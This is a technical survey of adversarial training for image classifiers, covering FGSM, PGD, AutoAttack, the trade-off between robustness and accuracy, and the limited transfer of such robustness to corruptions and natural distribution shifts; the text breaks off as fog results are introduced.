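# Adversarial training and distribution shift: why robustness to small worst-case perturbations carries over poorly to corrupted and naturally shifted data

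## Two meanings of robustness, and how adversarial training works

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "school bus" to a picture. Training on labelled examples adjusts the network's weights, often many millions of numbers, to lower a loss, a score that grows when the network gives the right label a low probability. The network's standard accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly, using images that come from the same source as the training images but were kept out of training.

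Standard accuracy doesn't measure how well a network handles small changes to its images, and researchers use the word "robust" for two different properties. A network is robust in the first sense if its label for an image stays the same even when someone who knows the network searches for the most harmful small change. It is robust in the second sense if it still works when images change for reasons unrelated to the network, such as fog, a cheap sensor or a different photographer. Adversarial training aims at the first kind of robustness, and the details of the method help explain why one might or might not expect it to provide the second.

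### Adversarial examples and the norm ball

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value still in its valid range. This is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine that follows the gradient of the network's loss. The method worked on every network they tried, and they named the resulting inputs adversarial examples. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet, a prominent network of the time, labels a row of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes too faint to notice. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

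On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and still measured an accuracy of 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. So the direction of a change can matter far more than its size. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on a different training set, so a single unlucky training run is unlikely to be the cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the problem in much the same way, as two inputs that look identical and are a tiny distance apart but receive different labels.

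An algorithm needs a precise definition of "too faint to notice", so researchers set a maximum distance between the original image and the altered one. For example, the CIFAR-10 dataset contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be written as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The norm ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all such lists within distance ε of it. If distance means the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm), this ball is geometrically a box. A radius of 8/255 then lets each of the 3,072 numbers change by up to eight levels, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

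The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows one value to change by half its range, all 3,072 values to change by about 2.3 levels each, or anything in between. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The sets of changes these norms allow overlap but are not the same. For example, a corner of the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 is a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the center, well outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5.

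Those radii are conventions, chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to perturbations within these radii as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

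### From one gradient step to a training method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why changing each pixel by a few levels can do harm. Suppose the model computes a score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and adding the results. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. Each input still changes by only ε, but the effect on the score grows with n, and an RGB image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Random noise pushes the score up as often as down, so most of its effect cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, though not linear, consist of parts that behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

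Their argument doubles as a recipe. Backpropagation, the calculation that tells the training procedure how the loss depends on each weight, can just as cheaply give its dependence on each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes that gradient once, throws away everything except the signs, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

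Here θ is the weights, y the correct label and L the loss. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the field's best-known picture, a panda that the network GoogLeNet labels a gibbon after one such step. The step used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store.

Since the attack was so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could afford to run it during training. They gave half the weight in the loss to ordinary images and half to freshly attacked ones. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, an ordinary network got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong, and this early form of adversarial training cut the figure to 17.9%. As a control they also trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, depending on the kind of noise. Practice on random changes was close to useless against chosen ones. (The reverse question,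 what practice on chosen changes does for random ones, is a good part of the later dispute.)

The version that most later work uses comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote down what a robust network should achieve before asking how to get there:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

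For an image x with label y, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ in the norm ball can cause. The attacker solves this inner problem. The expectation averages these worst-case losses over the data, and the trainer solves the outer problem by choosing the weights that minimize the average. If the average were nearly zero, the network would resist every attack in the ball, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

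FGSM is a crude, one-step attempt at the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and corrects its course on the way:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball back to its surface. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each value to the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a radius of eight pixel levels and seven steps of two levels each.

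During one training step, a pixel value that starts at 120 can move between 112 and 128. The procedure holds the weights fixed and picks a random starting point in the ball, which might put this value at 123. If raising the value raises the loss, the first step moves it to 125 and the second to 127. The third would move it to 129, so the projection cuts it back to 128. The procedure recomputes the gradient at each new point because the other 3,071 values have moved too, and if the gradient's sign for this value has flipped, the value comes down again. FGSM cannot make this correction because it computes the gradient only once. After seven steps, the training procedure takes the altered image with its original label and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, as in ordinary training. When the same image turns up again, the weights have changed, so the procedure must compute a new attack.

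Adversarial training could fail in two ways. First, the inner search might get stuck in a poor local maximum, so the network would train on weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though hardly proof, that other gradient-based searches would do no better. Second, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss at the worst point found might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem rules this out when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues concede that real networks meet neither condition, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

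Adversarial training with seven attack steps per weight update takes roughly eight passes through the network where ordinary training needs one. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) report in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that the one-step version only doubles the computation. They note that one step works as well as many at small radii. At larger radii, it can fail badly because the network learns to withstand only FGSM. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure at a radius of eight, where networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

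### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At a fixed perturbation radius, its accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly under every change in the ball. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. A successful attack proves that an image is not safe, but an image that survives one attack might still be misclassified under a better one. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make the network look much more robust than it is.

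By 2020 the literature contained many estimates of robust accuracy that were too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributed much of the problem to PGD's fixed step size, which can be chosen badly, and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant. The network's decisions stay the same, so it is no more robust, but PGD stops working. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a defence by Atzmon and colleagues. Their improved PGD with cross-entropy put the defence's robust accuracy at 79.67%, when the true figure was at most 40.22%.

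Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

1. A version of PGD that begins with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
2. The same search with a different loss, a ratio of differences between output scores in which any constant multiplier cancels out.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
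4. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, not counting defences with random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The drop was small for Mądry and colleagues' network, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. But a defence by Pang and colleagues scored 89.48% against the first attack on the list and 0% against the second. FAB found no adversarial examples against a defence by Xiao and colleagues, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. None of the four attacks would have been safe to rely on alone. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. Comparisons between the two kinds of robustness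 need such a test, because a defence that merely hides its gradients would otherwise look like a robust network that does poorly in fog.

### Tests that nobody aimed at the model

The other kind of test has no attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two side by side. Adversarial robustness takes the worst case over small changes tailored to the classifier. Corruption robustness takes an average:

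$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C} \left[ P_{(x,y)}\left( f(c(x)) = y \right) \right]$$

In this formula, c is a corruption such as fog or motion blur, drawn from a set C independently of f. A network can fail on a few corruptions and still have high average accuracy, but under adversarial attack an image counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation δ causes a misclassification.

The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 computer-generated corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. RobustBench scores a model on these sets by its unweighted average accuracy over types and severities. Ideally the average would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies, so a rare corruption such as frosted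 glass counts as much as a common one.

Corruptions start from an existing test image. Natural distribution shifts involve new images, and three test sets come up again and again.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, including the source website and the instructions for labellers, and assembled 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. They suspect the new images are slightly harder.

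To build *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the background, rotation and viewpoint assigned at random. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes. On the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet, performance drops by 40 to 45%. Clutter around the object may cause some of the drop, since *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022) reports a gain of 20 to 30% from running the models on the isolated object.

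ImageNet-R is a test set of familiar objects shown in media other than ordinary photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) describes its 30,000 images, which include paintings, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a standard network, has an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

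### Harmless changes outside the ball

The changes in these tests can be much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. If every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog is raised by 30 levels, the picture gets brighter, but anyone would still call it a frog. Its ℓ∞ distance from the original is 30/255, nearly four times the usual radius of 8/255, and its Euclidean distance is about 6.5, thirteen times the usual 0.5. (The Euclidean distance is a little lower for a bright picture, because values stop at 255.) Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce an even larger ℓ∞ distance, since a value at a sharp edge between black and white may change by the full 255 levels. Kireev and colleagues note that common corruptions generally lie very far from the clean image, and for that reason call the use of adversarial training against them "not obvious".

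Natural shifts don't even have a perturbation distance to measure. A new photograph of somebody else's chair, taken in another room and from another angle, is not an altered copy of any test image, so there is no original to put at the centre of a ball.

The min-max objective therefore covers only a very small region around each image. A network that is right everywhere in the ball is also right about any fog faint enough to stay inside it, but the objective does not cover thicker fog. Training can still affect how the network classifies images outside the balls, because it changes the weights and the network uses the same weights for every image. Does training against the worst change within eight levels make a network better or worse at classifying foggy images, new photographs and embroidered frogs, or does it make no difference?

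## The cost in accuracy on ordinary images, 2018 onwards

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. If a network starts ten percentage points behind an ordinary one, its accuracy must fall by ten points less on foggy pictures or new photographs just to match the ordinary network there. The size and cause of the initial loss therefore matter for the rest of this report.

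Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank and eventually turned into a loss. The loss might seem surprising, because data augmentation, such as training on rotated or mirrored copies of images, often improves accuracy, and adversarial training looks like an extreme form of it in which every copy is the most confusing one available.

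On all of CIFAR-10, the standard network scored 92.20%. Adversarially trained versions scored 89.64% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Filling half of each training batch with unaltered images raised the 8/255 network's score to 84.72% but lowered its robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

### A model in which the cost is unavoidable

To show that such a conflict can be real, and not just a flaw in the training method, Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple classification task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

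$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred only 0.03 to the correct side of zero, so its sign is right about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cuts the standard deviation to 0.01, which puts the centre three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, which gives much better standard accuracy than the strong feature.

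Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Pushing each weak feature 0.06 towards the wrong label moves its centre to 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, which makes the average wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature equals +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most

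$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Counting inputs makes the reason visible. In about 500 of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, and the weak ones point to the true label. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can afford 100 errors, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of those 500 conflicts, or 20%. After the attack, the two kinds of feature conflict in 9,500 inputs, and this time the strong feature is right. These inputs have exactly the same distribution as the ordinary conflicts, so the classifier has no way to tell them apart and still follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time. It gets at most 1,900 of the 10,000 right. (In the other 500 attacked inputs, all the features point the wrong way. A classifier could get some of these right only by making errors on ordinary inputs where all the features agree, which is a worse use of its 100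 errors.)

The formula gives the same 19%, since 0.95/0.05 × 0.01 = 0.19. The bound is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 95% at 95% standard accuracy, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 76 points.

More data would not help here, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. However, Tsipras and colleagues designed the task so that no classifier could be both 99% accurate and robust, whereas people seem to manage both with photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle cues that people ignore. They add that ordinary training may lead networks to use such cues even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

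They also looked for the pattern in real data, using a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier. Adding the other pixels back raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

### Useful features that a person cannot see

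A linear classifier on two digits is a long way from a deep network on photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, took the idea further. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels of ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

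$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature, such as the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, meets the first condition but not the second. Non-robust features differ from spurious ones. A grassy background is spurious because it does not determine which animal is standing on it, but it is robust because a faint change can't easily erase it.

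Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful non-robust features by training a network on mislabelled pictures. They chose a random class for each picture and altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, then stored with the label "cat". To a person, nearly the whole training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it nevertheless scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, with the correct labels. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original data scored 95.3%. The faint perturbations were almost the only thing connecting the pictures to their labels, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real images of the labelled classes.

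An altered dog image might pick up a trace of a visible, robust cat feature, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh that found a small amount of such leakage. A second version of their experiment avoids this problem by assigning labels with a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog is labelled "cat". The visible features are then consistently paired with the wrong label, and a network that learned only those features would label real dogs as cats. The network trained on this version still reached 43.7% test accuracy.

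They also built a training set with few non-robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with good standard and robust accuracy. When they used a standard network to make the adjustments, the network trained on those pictures had good standard accuracy but almost no robustness.

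This is a natural explanation for the cost, because adversarial training discourages a network from using features that an attacker can reverse, and some of those features were helping it on the test set. But Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features. They also describe a dataset on which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Fragile features therefore force a trade-off only if there is too little robust information to replace them, or if the training method fails to find it.

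### Splitting the error in two

If there is a trade-off, a designer would at least like to control it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple identity. A network fails on an image in the robust sense if it mislabels the unaltered image, or if it labels that image correctly but gives a different label somewhere in the norm ball. So

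$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

where the natural error is the ordinary error rate, and the boundary error is the share of images that the network gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training at 8/255 raised the natural error from 7.8% to 20.4% and cut the boundary error from 92.2% to 37.6%.

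The usual adversarial loss compares the output on the attacked image with the label, which mixes the two errors together. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives each its own term:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

The first term rewards the correct label on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises any difference between the outputs on the image and on its attacked copy, whatever the label is.

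With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.1 gave 91.31% standard and 26.53% robust accuracy, a weight of 1 gave 87.01% and 44.68%, and a weight of 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%. Going from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered standard accuracy by about 4, while going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 and lowered standard accuracy by about 5. These robust accuracies come from 20 steps of PGD, so they are probably a little high. On MNIST, standard accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights.

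Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the two errors must conflict. They divide a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels, so the attacker can move any point into a stripe with the opposite label. The perfect classifier then has a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% for both errors. The example has little bearing on photographs, because the attacker changes the correct label, which researchers try to avoid when they choose a radius for images.

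### How much of the cost comes from too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, build on that objection. If the perturbations are imperceptible, people are both accurate and robust classifiers. Networks can presumably represent such a classifier too, since they can fit even random labels. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from limited training data. When Raghunathan and colleagues used more labelled images from CIFAR-10, the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed.

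A linear case with three inputs shows how correct extra examples can hurt accuracy. Suppose the true rule adds the first and third inputs and ignores the second, so its coefficients are (1, 0, 1). The only training point is (0, 0, 1). It fixes the third coefficient, and a method that picks the smallest coefficients consistent with the data sets the other two to zero. Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The smallest values that fit for the first two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5. The first is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct before, is now wrong. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, the overall error goes up. Enough further points would fix all the coefficients and remove the harm.

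Tsipras and colleagues saw the accuracy gap between standard and adversarially trained models appear as they added data, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw it shrink. Both could be right about different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues point to theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the gap for a weak attacker first grows as data is added, then shrinks to zero. For an attacker strong enough to change the true label, the gap never closes.

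The extra images do not need human labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses robust self-training. This method trains a standard network on the labelled images, uses it to label many unlabelled ones, and then runs robust training on both sets. When Raghunathan and colleagues combined it with PGD training and 500,000 unlabelled images, standard accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

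Standard training reached 95.2% without the extra images and 96.4% with them. When both networks were trained on the same images, the extra data reduced the accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6 in this experiment. The loss is 3.4 points if only the adversarially trained network gets the extra images, but that comparison is less fair because standard training benefits from them too. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that self-training can remove the loss completely, but only for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data.

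Training for worst-case robustness doesn't always reduce standard accuracy, because the effect also depends on the type of perturbation. Training against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts in position raised standard accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Where the cost stands

Later work applied the data argument on a much larger scale. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The table compares it and some other adversarially trained networks with standard models.

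| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Adversarially trained network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leading entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.44% (reference network) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leading entry | 75.22% | 42.66% | 92.12% (reference network) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.4% | about 40% | 78.48% (same architecture) |
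| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 81.07% (ViT-B/16, a different architecture) |

The two reference networks come from *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares leaderboard entries with standard models. Measured against them, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still nearly 6 points. The loss is only 1.5 points when measured against the older standard network in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, which reached 95.2%, but that network is smaller and was trained without the synthetic images. *VanillaBench* also reports a substantial loss between networks of the same architecture, but its CIFAR-10 chart stops at 64% robust accuracy and so leaves out the strongest current entries. The gap is about 17 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and RobustBench lists 50 million synthetic images for the leading entry there.

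The clearest ImageNet comparison is in *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which lists standard and robust versions of the same architectures. At 4/255, the robust version is less accurate by 12 points for ResNet-50 and 10 for Wide ResNet-50-2. At 1/255, the gap is only about 4 points for each. Newer architectures have higher absolute accuracy. On a sample of 1,000 images, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 79.1% standard and 53.1% robust accuracy for one robust Swin-B, a type of transformer, compared with 70.5% and 40.0% for the robust Wide ResNet. An adversarially trained network can therefore now beat an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.15%) on clean photographs, though a modern standard network still beats both.

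The 62.12% for Swin-L deserves some caution. MeanSparse is an operation added to an already trained network, and on CIFAR-10 a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a better-adapted attack.

### When the fragile features are wrong

Two recent papers question whether non-robust features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues made them seem. *Natural Jammers* summarises *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) as arguing that these features are shortcuts, useful for supervised training but not for other ways of learning. That would make them a less general property of images, but it would not reduce the accuracy lost by the classifiers in the table, which are all supervised.

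*Natural Jammers* looks for clean photographs on which fragile features do harm. It mainly compares a standard ResNet-50 with one trained against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 1. Of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard network alone classified 5,002 correctly and the robust network alone classified 2,140 correctly, which makes the robust network 5.7 points less accurate overall. Across 17 robust networks, the images that only the robust network got right made up 3 to 5% of the set, while those that only the standard network got right made up roughly 8 to 21%.

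Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2,140 failures to fine patterns that mislead the standard network. When they filtered out fine detail, the network got 31.8% of these images right. But they had selected images that the network got wrong, so any change could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the group and 873 new ones in, which suggests that many of the failures are borderline cases. Two standard networks from separate training runs would also disagree on some images, and we would need to know how many before blaming fragile features for all 2,140 failures.

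Even if the explanation is right, it fits the earlier account fairly well. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as an average over images, so a useful feature can point to the wrong label on some of them. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the weak features is wrong on about one in a thousand ordinary inputs, and the strong feature is usually right when that happens. The 5.7 points are the net loss in accuracy, after subtracting the images on which ignoring fragile features helped.

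## Why it helps with noise but not with fog, 2019

Fragile features may explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, but that explanation doesn't cover noisy or foggy ones. Two 2019 papers, both co-written by Justin Gilmer and Ekin Cubuk of Google Brain, addressed those cases. One gave a geometric reason to expect adversarial training to help with random noise, and the other tried to explain why it made networks less accurate on foggy images.

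### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that an adversarial example close to an image is unsurprising if the network sometimes misclassifies noisy copies of that image. They use Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel value a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ.

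Suppose a linear classifier gets an image right, and its decision boundary, which is flat, lies at a distance d. Everything on the far side of the boundary counts as an error, because the noise doesn't change the true label. A noisy copy ends up there only if the noise carries it more than d in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary. Movement in any other direction runs parallel to the boundary and makes no difference. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so its component in that one direction also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

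$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. (Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so the distance comes out positive.)

Ford and colleagues work through an example where the noise has σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. One per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its centre, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is about 0.17 in three dimensions but about 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The gap is this large because nearly all of the noise's length goes into directions that don't move the image towards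 the error, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that does.

The formula also implies that the error rate on noisy copies must fall sharply to move the nearest error much farther away. If the classifier got one noisy copy in a million wrong instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would be 0.48 away, only about twice as far. A distance of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, would require an error rate of about three in ten million.

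Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within a distance of 1. For a linear classifier, that error would be at 2.33 times the noise level. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to this, both after ordinary training and after training on noisy images (Gaussian data augmentation). The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate, but adversarial training had the larger effect on distance and Gaussian augmentation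 had the larger effect on noise tolerance.

The formula can be well off for individual images. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest image with that label, and a PGD search targeting that class found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an image labeled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

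### A bound with no assumption about the boundary

Ford and colleagues' other argument works for a boundary of any shape, but it measures distances from the noisy copies instead of from the clean image. Take all the noisy copies of one image, let μ again be the share that the network gets wrong, and let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, gives

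$$\varepsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the same expression as before, and the two sides are equal when the errors fill a half-space, so a flat boundary is the best case. At the same error rate, the noisy copies are closer to an error if the errors are in scattered pockets or behind a crinkled boundary. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error for any classifier.

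Ford and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this bound. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy to find the nearest error they could, and recorded the median distance. All five networks they tested were close to the bound. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved errors farther from the noisy copies, mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, which is the only way a network near the bound can gain much distance.

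Lowering the error rate in noise is difficult even when a network is trained on noisy images. One network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Another network, trained and tested with σ = 0.1, still misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of about 40% of its test images. By the inequality, at least half of the noisy copies of each of those images lie within 0.31 of an error.

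The inequality allows a clean image to be far from any error even if the model misclassifies many images farther out. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network seems to be such a case. It resists small changes to clean digits, but in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. When Ford and colleagues turned random pixels black, it scored 27.5% and the standard network 81.4%. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned a threshold that turns each pixel black or white. This removes small changes to a clean digit, where nearly every pixel is already black or white. Noise can move a pixel close to the threshold, where a small change can flip it.

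Testing on noisy images is also an easy way to check new defences, because it needs no attack. Ford and colleagues tried six kinds of published ImageNet defence, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to hide gradients without removing errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But the MNIST network would have failed the same check, so a poor score in noise doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective.

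### What happened in fog

Both arguments are about Gaussian noise, which moves a picture a random step in all 3,072 directions. Fog brightens and fades a picture in a smooth pattern, so neither argument applies to it. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C anyway.

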